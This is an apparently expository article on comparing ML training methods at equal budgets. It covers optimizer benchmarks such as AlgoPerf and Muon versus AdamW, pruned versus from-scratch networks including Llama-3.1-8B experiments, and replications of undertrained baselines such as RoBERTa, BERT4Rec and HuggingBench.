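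Semenov and colleagues also found a published result that depended on the settings of a popular training program. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW in training with a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, very little weight decay and an extra term in the objective. When Semenov and colleagues let the rate fall to 1%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term, AdamW beat SOAP on a model of 583 million weights trained for the Chinchilla length.

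### Equal data and equal time

Most of these comparisons measure the training budget in tokens. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that good implementations can keep the extra work of matrix-based optimizers below 10% of each step. The extra work can be far larger on small models. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and on an image classifier trained on two versions of CIFAR-100, one of which has up to 100 times as many pictures in some categories as in others. Each optimizer had 23 trial configurations per task, and the final runs used five matched seeds.

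| Task | Equal data (test error) | Equal time (validation error) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million weights | Muon better by 4.8% | AdamW better by 3.6% |
| Language, 33.6 million weights | Muon better by 7.0% | AdamW better by 0.7% |
| Images, balanced categories | Muon better by 11.5% | Muon better by 39.7% |
| Images, unbalanced categories | Muon better by 26.0% | Muon better by 41.1% |

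Muon beat AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs when both trained on the same amount of data. But Muon's updates took 56% to 70% of its training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, and it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. So when both trained for the same amount of time, AdamW did better on both language models, although the gap on the larger one was within the uncertainty.

The equal-time result probably understates Muon's performance. Akhtar and colleagues seem to have taken both comparisons from the same runs of 5,000 steps. When AdamW finished, Muon had completed only about 1,900 steps on the smaller language model, and its learning rate was still at roughly three-quarters of the peak. A fairer test would give Muon its own schedule of 1,900 steps, since a run stopped partway through its schedule usually scores worse than one scheduled to end at that step. Muon's win on the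 images is more reliable because it came despite this disadvantage.

Akhtar and colleagues also used this experiment to measure how much each optimizer depends on tuning. They drew random subsets of the 23 configurations and compared the best in each subset with the best of all 23. With a single random configuration, Muon's average error over the run was 13.7% higher than its best, and AdamW's was 7.5% higher. With ten configurations, both were within 1% of their best. An equal tuning budget can therefore favour AdamW if the budget is very small.

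Results from much larger models are more favourable to the new optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained models with several billion weights on trillions of tokens, and SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, both stayed stable while AdamW got worse. By contrast, Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would end up slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. The much larger batches may explain part of the difference. The 2026 study also transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates, which takes much less computation than a separate search but may suit some optimizers better than others.

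### AlgoPerf's rules

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes AlgoPerf, a competition set up by an MLCommons working group in which inventors submit their own training methods. It first ran with eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition, image classification and predicting clicks on advertisements. Each task fixes the data, the model and a target score on validation data, and the winner is the submission that reaches the target soonest on a standard machine. Submissions can change how the weights update, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the selection of training examples, but not the model.

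This design removes the training-budget confound, because extra epochs add to a method's time. According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, the time limits for the first competition ranged from about 2 hours for advertising clicks to about 21 hours for one of the image models. A submission that misses the target within the limit gets no credit for that task.

The rules also charge for tuning, in one of two ways:

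- Under external tuning, the inventors specify a range of hyper-parameters, which must be the same for every task. The organisers try five settings from that range and keep the fastest run. They repeat this five times with different seeds and use the median.
- Under self-tuning, a submission runs as it is. Any time it spends on finding good settings counts as training time.

To calculate the final score, the organisers find the share of tasks on which a submission came within a given factor of the fastest time, and average this share over all factors from 1 to 4. For example, if there were two tasks and a submission was fastest on one and took 2.5 times the best time on the other, its share would be 50% up to a factor of 2.5 and 100% from there to 4, giving a score of 0.75. A submission that is fastest on every task scores 1. Because scores depend on the fastest times, a strong new entrant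 can lower everyone else's.

### Results of the first competition

Ten teams sent 18 submissions, and testing them took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed the results. The winner under external tuning was Distributed Shampoo, another matrix-based optimizer. The baseline was a tuned NAdamW. The table gives each method's time as a fraction of the limit:

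| Task | NAdamW baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising clicks | 0.94 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Medical scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Images, ResNet-50 | missed target | missed target | |
| Images, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5% |
| Properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |
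| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |

On average, Distributed Shampoo took about 28% less time than the baseline. This average counts a missed target as reached exactly at the time limit, which favors methods that often fail. One submission reached the target on only four of the eight tasks and still ranked third by this average. On translation, the task in this round closest to language modelling, Distributed Shampoo took only 7% less time.

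Only one submission reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and none reached all eight targets. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two tasks and won mainly because it rarely missed a target. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages past weights instead of lowering the learning rate, won under self-tuning. It was about 8% faster than the baseline on average, although it took about a third longer on one speech task. No other self-tuning submission beat the baseline.

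The organisers had ties to some of the winning methods. Mike Rabbat, who co-wrote the analysis, had helped write a published implementation of Distributed Shampoo. But the organisers ran every submission under the same published rules and released the code and logs. The prize rules also accounted for ties between competitors and the heads of the working group. MLCommons awarded $25,000 for the external-tuning win and nothing for self-tuning, partly because the baselines were so hard to beat.

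### The 2026 round

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report on a second round, which covered only the self-tuning rules. It had 13 submissions, used newer machines and added a ninth task, training a language model on educational web pages. Each submission had to use the same hyper-parameters for all nine tasks, apart from the batch size. The time limit for the language model was about 13 hours.

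| Submission | Overall score | Overall rank | Time on the language model, as a fraction of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | 0.568 | 1 | missed target |
| AdEMAMix with a very long warm-up | 0.519 | 2 | 0.38 |
| NAdamW baseline from the first round | 0.451 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Muon, faster implementation | 0.423 | 6 | 0.32 |
| AdEMAMix with a scaled warm-up | 0.246 | 12 | 0.27 |

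The second-placed submission used AdEMAMix but was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix phases in an extra running average over a warm-up, which this submission set to 500,000 steps. The tasks were planned for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the extra average never had much effect. A reader who saw only the rankings might have credited it with a strong result that came from AdamW.

The version that did use the idea came twelfth overall but tied for the fastest time on the language model, taking 37% less time than the NAdamW baseline. Muon took 26% less. These results partly fit both sides of the earlier dispute. AdEMAMix beat Muon, as Semenov and colleagues found, and Muon beat both the NAdamW baseline and the submission that amounted to AdamW, as Wen and colleagues found. But an older version of Schedule-Free AdamW was as fast as AdEMAMix and faster than Muon. These submissions each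 used one configuration for all nine tasks, so the times don't show how fast each optimizer could be with settings chosen for language models.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues measured the effect of that restriction by running 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on every task. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time to reach the target, so a score of 2 means a run reached the target in half the limit. For runs that missed the target, they projected when those runs would have reached it.

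| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | Best single setting for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 |

Muon was 31% faster than NAdamW when each task had its own settings, but 6% slower when all tasks shared one setting. The figures for separate settings are probably too optimistic because the researchers used the same runs to choose the best of 100 configurations and to measure its speed.

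The choice of target also changed the ranking. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made every target 10% easier, the AdEMAMix version with the scaled warm-up rose from twelfth place to second. The AdamW-like version fell from second to seventh, and the NAdamW baseline from fourth to eighth. Easier targets favor methods that make quick progress early in training over those that improve more later.

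## Pruned networks against networks trained from scratch at equal budgets

In the optimizer benchmarks, it is clear what to count because each method trains one network in one run, but pruning takes at least two runs. Researchers train a large network, remove the parts that seem to matter least, and then train the remainder for a while to recover lost accuracy, a stage called retraining or fine-tuning. The smaller network is often nearly as accurate as the large one.

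The natural baseline is a network of the same small size trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. If the pruned network retrains for 20 epochs and the baseline also trains for 20, the pruned network has still used more computation in total. Its starting weights come from a large network that may have trained for 90 epochs, each of which took more computation than an epoch of the small one.

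There are two main kinds of pruning. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as layers or filters (the pattern detectors in an image network), and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. It usually preserves accuracy better, but most hardware runs the pruned network no faster than the original.

### Scratch-E and Scratch-B

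*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested the usual view that the weights a pruned network inherits are valuable. It covered six structured pruning methods and one unstructured method, and trained each small network from scratch with two different budgets. Scratch-E gives the small network the same number of epochs as the large one. Scratch-B gives it about the same amount of computation, which means more epochs because each epoch takes less computation, and the learning-rate schedule is stretched in proportion.

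On the two CIFAR datasets, the large networks trained for 160 epochs, the pruned ones retrained for 40, and each experiment had five seeds. On ImageNet the figures were 90 and 20 epochs. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and what was removed | Large network | Pruned and retrained | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, some filters | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
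| ResNet-34, more filters | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, 50% of filters | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-50, 30% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.06 | 74.77 | 75.70 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

In the first three rows, which use structured pruning, both networks trained from scratch beat the pruned one. Liu had invented the method in the VGG-11 row himself, so he had no obvious interest in this result. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good small design, and that the inherited weights add little.

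Unstructured pruning gave a different result. On CIFAR, Scratch-B roughly matched the pruned networks until 95% of the weights were removed, after which it sometimes did worse. On ImageNet, it mostly did worse. For ResNet-50 with 60% of its weights removed, Scratch-B's larger budget closed only about half of the gap left by Scratch-E.

### Counting the epochs

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, restate Scratch-B as a formula. Suppose the large network needs F1 arithmetic operations per example and trains for K1 epochs, and the pruned network needs F2 and retrains for K2 epochs. For each training example, the whole process takes K1·F1 + K2·F2 operations. A small network trained from scratch for E epochs takes E·F2. Setting the two equal gives

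E = (K1·F1 + K2·F2) / F2 = K1(F1/F2) + K2.

In an invented example, the large network trains for 90 epochs, pruning halves the operations, and the pruned network retrains for 20 epochs. The network trained from scratch should then get 90 × 2 + 20 = 200 epochs. Other ways of counting give very different budgets for the same baseline:

| What the baseline's budget has to match | Epochs from scratch |
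|---|---|
| Retraining only | 20 |
| The large network's epochs | 90 |
| All epochs | 110 |
| All computation | 200 |

Liu and colleagues left the retraining epochs out of the formula, and on ImageNet they never more than doubled the number of epochs, however much computation pruning had saved. In the example, their Scratch-B run would last 180 epochs instead of 200. The cap matters more when pruning is severe. One pruned version of VGG-16, another image network, needed only a fifteenth of the original operations, so equal computation would have required 1,350 epochs, even without counting retraining. Liu and colleagues trained the same small network from scratch for only 180 epochs. Its accuracy was still 11.58 points below the large network's, compared with 11.61 for the pruned version. With the 90 epochs of Scratch-E, it was 14.36 points below.

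Both shortcuts put training from scratch at a disadvantage, which strengthens the finding on structured pruning. It weakens the finding on unstructured pruning, because the networks trained from scratch might have done better on ImageNet with their full budget.

The formula omits the computation used to decide what to remove. This is negligible for methods that only rank the filters, but other methods spend several epochs pushing unwanted weights towards zero, and those epochs should be included in the total.

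### Why pruning studies disagree

Wang and colleagues blame the conflicting results on the lack of an agreed standard for a fair comparison and on poor retraining settings, which many researchers used because they didn't realise that pruning makes a network harder to train.

Most pruning papers only ensure that every method starts from the same large network, and the retraining varies widely. A simple 2017 method, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, used 20 epochs of retraining at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. By 2021, one method used 180 epochs, starting from a rate of 0.01. A newer method could therefore beat the older one just by retraining for longer.

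Wang and colleagues retrained networks pruned with the 2017 method for 90 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.01. A ResNet-50 with its operations cut by a factor of 2.31 reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared this with the published scores of ten newer methods that cut operations by the same factor or less. Seven scored lower, and the other three scored at most 0.35 points higher. Some of the newer methods had also retrained briefly, one for only 30 epochs, so their scores may be too low as well.

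A low learning rate can leave a pruned network undertrained even when the number of epochs is equal. In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-34 for 60 epochs on a 100-category part of ImageNet, removed 95% of the filters in the layers they were pruning, and retrained it for another 60. Accuracy was 77.81% when retraining started from a rate of 0.01 and 70.53% when it started from 0.001. With 180 more epochs, the lower-rate run reached 77.33%, so the higher rate mostly helped the network reach a similar accuracy sooner.

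Retraining a pruned network for longer doesn't always help. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) reports tests on BERT with 90% of its weights removed. Extending the retraining to eight epochs raised the score from 42.5 to 47.2 on a test of grammatical judgement, but lowered it from 82.2 to 81.6 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

These findings apply to the 2018 study, which kept the 2017 method's original ImageNet settings of 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. Liu and colleagues tried retraining for up to 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and saw almost no gain, but they kept the learning rate low. Wang and colleagues had already argued in *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) that this low rate explained why pruning seemed to have no value.

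The 2023 paper compared pruning with training from scratch again, on the same part of ImageNet, with at least three runs per result. The network trained from scratch always had 120 epochs. In the equal-epoch comparison, the large network trained for 30 epochs and the pruned one retrained for 90, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. The equal-computation comparison divided the first 30 epochs by the factor by which pruning reduced computation. With 95% of the filters removed, that factor was about 12, so the large network trained for only 2.5 epochs. Those 2.5 epochs took about as much computation as 30 epochs of the pruned network, which brings the total to 120 with the 90 epochs of retraining.

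| Filters removed | From scratch | Pruned, equal epochs | Pruned, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.68 | 85.27 | 85.45 |
| 50% | 82.90 | 85.48 | 84.85 |
| 70% | 82.45 | 83.83 | 83.64 |
| 90% | 79.37 | 81.56 | 79.65 |
| 95% | 76.67 | 79.57 | 75.79 |

At equal epochs, pruned networks do better than networks trained from scratch in every row. At equal computation, they do better up to 70% pruning, equally well at 90%, and slightly worse at 95%, by less than one standard deviation of the from-scratch runs. So Liu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't hold for moderate pruning when the retraining is good.

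But Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and several ways of splitting the 120 epochs for the pruned networks, and only one schedule for the baseline. They acknowledge that a better schedule might exist for training from scratch too. When retraining continued the baseline's schedule, pruning had a clear lead only between 30% and 70%, and that lead was small. To compare two pruning methods, they suggest running each with both retraining recipes. This takes four runs, as does matching down and matching up together.

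### Llama-3.1-8B at 50 and 250 billion tokens

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in language models in *Small LLMs*. Two of them, Liu and Sun, had also written the 2018 study. The team trained a network with the design of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens of web text. They then removed half of its weights in eight ways and retrained each pruned network on another 50 billion tokens.

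Four of the methods were structured:

- Minitron-depth removes a block of consecutive layers.
- Minitron-width makes every layer narrower.
- FLAP removes internal channels and attention heads, the units that pass information between words.
- Sheared LLaMA learns which components to drop while the network trains.

The other four came from Wanda and SparseGPT, which set individual weights to zero. Each has an unstructured version and a "2:4" version, which removes exactly two weights in every group of four so that some processors can exploit the pattern. Liu and Sun also helped invent Wanda.

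For every pruned network, the researchers trained two networks of the same shape from random weights. They trained one on the same 50 billion tokens used to retrain the pruned network, and the other on 250 billion tokens, which also counts the 200 billion used to train the large network. Every run had its own complete cosine schedule and a learning rate chosen from five in a short trial. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning. The last two columns show the pruned network's lead.

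| Method | Scratch, 50 billion | Pruned, retrained on 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion | Lead at equal retraining | Lead at equal total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 | +3.7 | −1.8 |
| Minitron-width | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 | +6.4 | −1.2 |
| FLAP | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 | +8.8 | +1.4 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 | +7.5 | +0.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
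| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 | +6.5 | +0.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 | +4.6 | −0.4 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | +5.6 | +1.2 |

When the network trained from scratch gets the same number of tokens as the pruned network gets for retraining, the pruned network scores higher in all eight comparisons, by 6.0 points on average. When the network trained from scratch gets the full 250 billion tokens, the pruned network scores higher in five comparisons and lower in three, and its average lead is 0.15 points.

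The gaps of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.4 points are within the noise. Xu and colleagues give a standard deviation for each test, based on its number of questions. Combining these gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for the average of all eight tests, and about 0.6 for the difference between two networks. The true uncertainty is greater because each network was trained only once. For some runs, two tables in the paper also give averages that differ by up to 0.9 points.

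Xu and colleagues summarise that, at equal total budgets, removing single weights keeps an advantage over training from scratch, while structured pruning only matches it or does worse. Both Minitron methods and both unstructured methods fit this pattern. But FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which are structured, stay ahead of networks trained from scratch, and SparseGPT's 2:4 version falls behind them.

FLAP's lead on accuracy comes mostly from one test of yes-or-no questions, where it is ahead by 8.7 points. On the other seven tests it leads by about 0.3 points on average. However, it also has the largest lead on perplexity, at 7.97 against 8.82 (lower is better). Sheared LLaMA's small lead on accuracy comes mainly from a 3.8-point gap on a science test with a standard deviation of 2.2.

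Each pruned network is compared with a baseline of the same shape trained from scratch, and some shapes learn better than others. FLAP's shape gave the weakest baseline at both training lengths. The structured shapes all have about 4.5 billion weights. Minitron-width's shape gave the best of their baselines trained on 250 billion tokens, at 67.5, which is 1.0 above the best structured pruned network. FLAP beats its own baseline, but a team free to choose the shape would have done better without pruning. The unstructured version of Wanda reached 68.1, but it ran no faster than the full-sized network on the Google processors in the study.

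### Equal tokens and equal computation

Matching the budgets at 250 billion tokens still favours pruning in one respect, because the large network needs more computation per token. Xu and colleagues report 32.9 trillion operations for one pass of the full network over 2,048 tokens, and 17.5 trillion for Minitron-depth's shape. By the Scratch-B formula, with tokens in place of epochs, the baseline should get 200 × (32.9/17.5) + 50 = 426 billion tokens. For the other three structured methods, it should get between 395 and 422 billion.

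The researchers also trained these baselines on 500 billion tokens, somewhat more than equal computation requires, and retrained pruned networks for longer. Average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion | Pruned, 200 + 250 billion | Scratch, 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 64.4 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Minitron-width | 66.3 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
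| FLAP | 66.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9 | 65.3 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

All four networks trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens score higher than the pruned networks retrained on 50 billion, although the network pruned with FLAP is only 0.4 points behind. Liu and colleagues found a similar result for structured pruning in image networks.

The result changes again when the pruned networks retrain on 250 billion tokens, for a total of 450 billion. FLAP then beats the 500-billion-token baseline by 2.7 points and Sheared LLaMA beats it by 0.9, while the Minitron networks are within 0.3 points of theirs. The pruned networks in the main comparison may therefore have been undertrained, since only a fifth of the tokens went to retraining. But the 500-billion-token baselines now have the smaller budget when measured in operations. A baseline would need about 620 billion tokens to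 match FLAP's computation.

Pruned networks keep part of their early lead over networks trained from scratch for a long time. When the pruned networks were retrained on as many tokens as the networks trained from scratch, FLAP's lead fell from 16.4 points at 10 billion tokens to 3.8 at 500 billion, and Minitron-depth's fell from 10.9 to 0.8.

The advantage of pruning also depends on how much of the network researchers remove. When both networks trained on 50 billion tokens, Minitron-depth led by 3.7 points with half the weights removed and trailed by 0.2 with 81% removed. Minitron-width still led by 5.1 points at 81%, so the statement in Xu and colleagues' abstract that the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest ratio is true only of removing layers.

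### Which earlier training counts

Whether pruning beats training from scratch depends on how much of the large network's training the comparison counts, and the right amount to count varies with people's circumstances.

A team that can download a good large network doesn't have to train it. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B. With Minitron-width and 50 billion tokens of retraining, it scored 70.1, compared with 68.5 for the network trained from scratch on ten times as many tokens. Meta had trained the original on trillions of tokens, so the total budgets were far from equal, but the comparison is relevant to a team choosing between pruning a downloaded network and training a small one from scratch.

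Developers who already own the large network are in a similar position. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, pruned Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model from 80 billion weights to 23 billion. The pruned model averaged 73.45 over eight tests, while a network of the same shape trained from random weights on the same budget averaged 61.66. Both also learned to imitate the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation that Xu and colleagues did not test. The budget covers only the training after pruning, so the 11.8-point gap shows the benefit of starting from the large model's weights but doesn't account for the training that produced them.

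The compute left out of a comparison can be most of the total. Distillation without pruning raises the same problem. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), training three small models, including generating the large model's outputs for them to imitate, took about 4.4 × 10²² operations. Training the large model had taken 3.7 × 10²³, more than eight times as much. The paper describes the small models as needing 2 to 10 times less compute than competing ones, which is true only if the large model's training is not counted.

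Pruning during a single training run avoids the problem, because there is no separate large network whose training could be left out of the budget. *The Journey Matters* (2025) compared 80 schedules for removing weights gradually while a language model trains. At equal total computation, the pruned models were as good as models that kept all their weights, and they take less computation to use because they are smaller.

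Several small networks pruned from one large network can share its training budget. Liu and colleagues noted that pruning saves time in this case even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a team prunes four networks from Xu and colleagues' 200-billion-token model. Each network's budget is then 50 billion tokens of the original training plus 50 billion of its own, so the fair baseline gets 100 billion. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, Minitron-depth's baseline would score about 63.1 at that length. The pruned network scored 64.4, so it would lead by about 1.3 points, whereas it trails by 1.8 when its budget includes all 200 billion tokens of the original training.

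## Replications that train the baselines for longer

The pruning studies had to train their own baselines because nobody had published scores for small networks of exactly those shapes. When an older method does have a published score, researchers can train or configure it properly and check whether newer methods still beat it. In the replications below, the older methods usually scored much higher than their published results. Longer training explains most of the improvement in some replications and almost none in others.

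### BERT and ResNet-50

BERT was trained for a million steps in batches of 256 text sequences. By mid-2019 newer language models had overtaken it, including XLNet, which was trained on nearly ten times as much text and four times as many sequences. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's network and its task of filling in missing words. It changed other parts of the training recipe, such as the batch size and how words were hidden, and trained for up to 500,000 steps in batches of about 8,000. The table shows scores on a question-answering test (SQuAD 2.0) and a test of whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

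| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

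Only the number of steps changes over the last three rows, and the extra steps add 1.7 points on SQuAD and 0.9 on MNLI, about a quarter of RoBERTa's total gain over BERT. Longer training probably accounts for more than that, because the first RoBERTa run used the same sources of text as BERT but processed three times as many sequences. Its gain of 5.5 points on SQuAD therefore combines the effects of the new recipe and extra training.

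RoBERTa was behind XLNet on both tests after processing 0.8 billion sequences, and overtook it only after processing four times as many sequences as XLNet had. The study is good evidence that BERT was undertrained, but it doesn't show that XLNet's advantage would vanish at an equal budget. Liu, Ott and colleagues acknowledged that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

The retraining of ResNet-50 two years later also combined longer training with better settings. The original 90-epoch recipe reached 75.3% on ImageNet, and Wightman and colleagues raised this to 80.4% with 600 epochs. But their 100-epoch recipe already reached 78.1%, with smaller training images and about 63,000 steps, compared with 450,000 in the original. More than half of the 5.1-point rise therefore came from better settings at roughly the original number of epochs. The other 2.3 points came with six times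 as many epochs, full-sized images and extra techniques that slow learning at first and help only in long runs.

The long recipe didn't suit every network. A vision transformer did better with the 300-epoch recipe than with the 600-epoch one, and the larger ResNet-152 rose from 81.8% to 82.4% when the researchers regularized it more strongly. Wightman and colleagues concluded that training two designs in the same way isn't enough to compare them fairly. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reported that ResNets with improved training and scaling beat EfficientNets, a newer family, at every size. It too combined longer training with several other changes.

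### BERT4Rec in 40 papers

BERT4Rec is a 2019 recommendation model that learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history, much as BERT fills in hidden words in a sentence. Its inventors reported that it outperformed SASRec, a slightly older model that predicts each item from the ones before it, on all four of their datasets.

Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, checked whether later papers also found that BERT4Rec beat SASRec. Of the 370 papers that cited BERT4Rec, 40 were peer-reviewed and tested both models, with 134 comparisons on 46 datasets. The review counted a comparison as a win only if one model was ahead on every measure. BERT4Rec won 86 (64%), SASRec won 32 (24%), and 16 were ties.

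Some of the disagreement comes from differences between datasets. For example, SASRec won all five comparisons on a dataset of toy purchases, while BERT4Rec won seven of eight on MovieLens-20M, a large collection of film ratings. But results also differed between papers that used the same dataset. On the smaller MovieLens-1M, the original BERT4Rec paper reported BERT4Rec 10% ahead of SASRec on a ranking measure called NDCG@10, and a later paper reported it 47% behind.

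Petrov and Macdonald suspected the code, so they ran three public implementations and one of their own, all with default settings, on the original four datasets. In the main test, a model ranks the item a user actually chose next against 100 others, sampled so that popular items appear more often. The score is the percentage of users for whom the chosen item ranks in the top ten. Because the original paper gave only one number per dataset, they counted a result as replicated if it came within 5% of that number.

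| Dataset | BERT4Rec as published | Original code, default settings | Best BERT4Rec rerun | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 69.7 | 52.2 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| MovieLens-20M | 74.7 | 40.3 | 74.1 | 65.8 |
| Steam (video games) | 40.1 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| Beauty (products) | 30.3 | 11.0 | 23.4 | 11.1 |

Whether BERT4Rec beats SASRec depends on which implementation of BERT4Rec a researcher uses. The original code with default settings loses to SASRec on three datasets and nearly ties with it on Beauty. The best rerun beats SASRec on all four.

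### Thirty times the default training

The original code stops after 400,000 steps by default, which took about 44 minutes on MovieLens-1M. Petrov and Macdonald changed only the number of steps, from 200,000 up to 12.8 million. On this dataset, longer training alone brought the model within 5% of the published scores. This took almost 11 hours, about 15 times the default, for the top-ten score, and 21 hours, about 30 times the default, for NDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher the right item ranks.

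The BERT4Rec paper does not report the training time for its published scores. Anyone who ran its code unchanged, which is usually the careful choice, got an undertrained model. A full day of training per run also makes the baseline hard to tune.

Training length doesn't explain every discrepancy, though. On the Beauty dataset, Petrov and Macdonald trained the original code for up to 16 times the default length and still didn't get close to the published score. Their best result from any implementation was 23% below it.

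Computing time is also a poor guide to whether a model has finished learning. On MovieLens-1M, the version in a popular library called RecBole trained for 5.7 hours and scored 45.6, worse than the original code scored after 44 minutes. Another public version reached 67.0 in 18 minutes, with a larger network and a different history length. Petrov and Macdonald's version stopped only after 200 epochs without improvement on validation data, and it matched the published score in 48 minutes. The 21 hours were therefore due to the original code, and a team that switches to a better implementation can train a strong baseline in less than a twentieth of that time.

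### Undertrained copies as baselines

Petrov and Macdonald then looked at BERT4Rec's baseline scores in four papers that used MovieLens-1M. These papers ranked the right item against the whole catalogue, so the scores are lower. On the same measure, Petrov and Macdonald's fully trained BERT4Rec scored 28.2.

| Best method in the paper | Its score | BERT4Rec in the same paper | Lead in the paper | Lead over fully trained BERT4Rec |
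|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRec | 29.4 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| NOVA-BERT | 28.6 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| LightSANs | 22.8 | 22.1 | 0.7 | −5.4 |
| GRU4Rec+ | 22.4 | 16.0 | 6.4 | −5.8 |

DuoRec scored more than twice as high as its BERT4Rec baseline, but nearly all of that lead disappears against a fully trained BERT4Rec. Two of the four methods score below the fully trained model. The last column is only a rough guide because it compares scores from different set-ups, and Petrov and Macdonald asked for direct comparisons before anyone relies on it. The newer methods might also improve with longer training.

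Petrov and Macdonald varied the training length only for BERT4Rec, not for SASRec. They also limited SASRec to the last 50 items of each history, while their best BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M used 100, and users in that dataset have rated about 165 films on average. BERT4Rec's lead of six points could shrink if someone tuned SASRec as carefully.

The comparison with their own new model has a similar problem. They replaced the BERT network with a variant called ALBERT and reported a 6.4% improvement over their BERT4Rec. But they tried histories of 50, 100 and 200 items for the new model and reported the best result, which came from 200 items, so part of the gain may come from the longer history.

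### A 100-epoch cap in HuggingBench

Recommendation research also has a benchmark, HuggingBench, whose rules capped training. It tests how well programs recommend models, datasets and apps to users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Its data cover about 38,600 users and 25,000 items. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Michał Podstawski reran all eleven of its recommendation methods in 2026. Most scores matched the published ones almost exactly, so the original researchers had run their code correctly.

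Under the rules, training stops after 100 epochs, or earlier if the validation score, checked every 3 epochs, goes five checks without improving. Podstawski recorded why each run ended for 29 combinations of method and data, with three seeds each, using the configuration that did best on validation data. The 100-epoch limit ended eight of the 29 runs for each of two seeds and seven for the third, 23 in total. When he raised the limit to 500 epochs, 21 of the 23 improved, peaking between epochs 105 and 354.

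Some of the methods also use a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the items, such as which model derives from which. In three of the four released graphs, the item numbers didn't match those in the user data, so the programs attached facts to the wrong items. Podstawski corrected the graphs and tested both versions. The scores below are the average percentage of a user's held-out likes that appear in the top ten recommendations.

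| Method and data | Seeds cut off at 100 epochs | Limit of 100 | Limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 3 of 3 | 12.97 | 13.62 |
| DSL | 3 of 3 | 14.33 | 14.56 |
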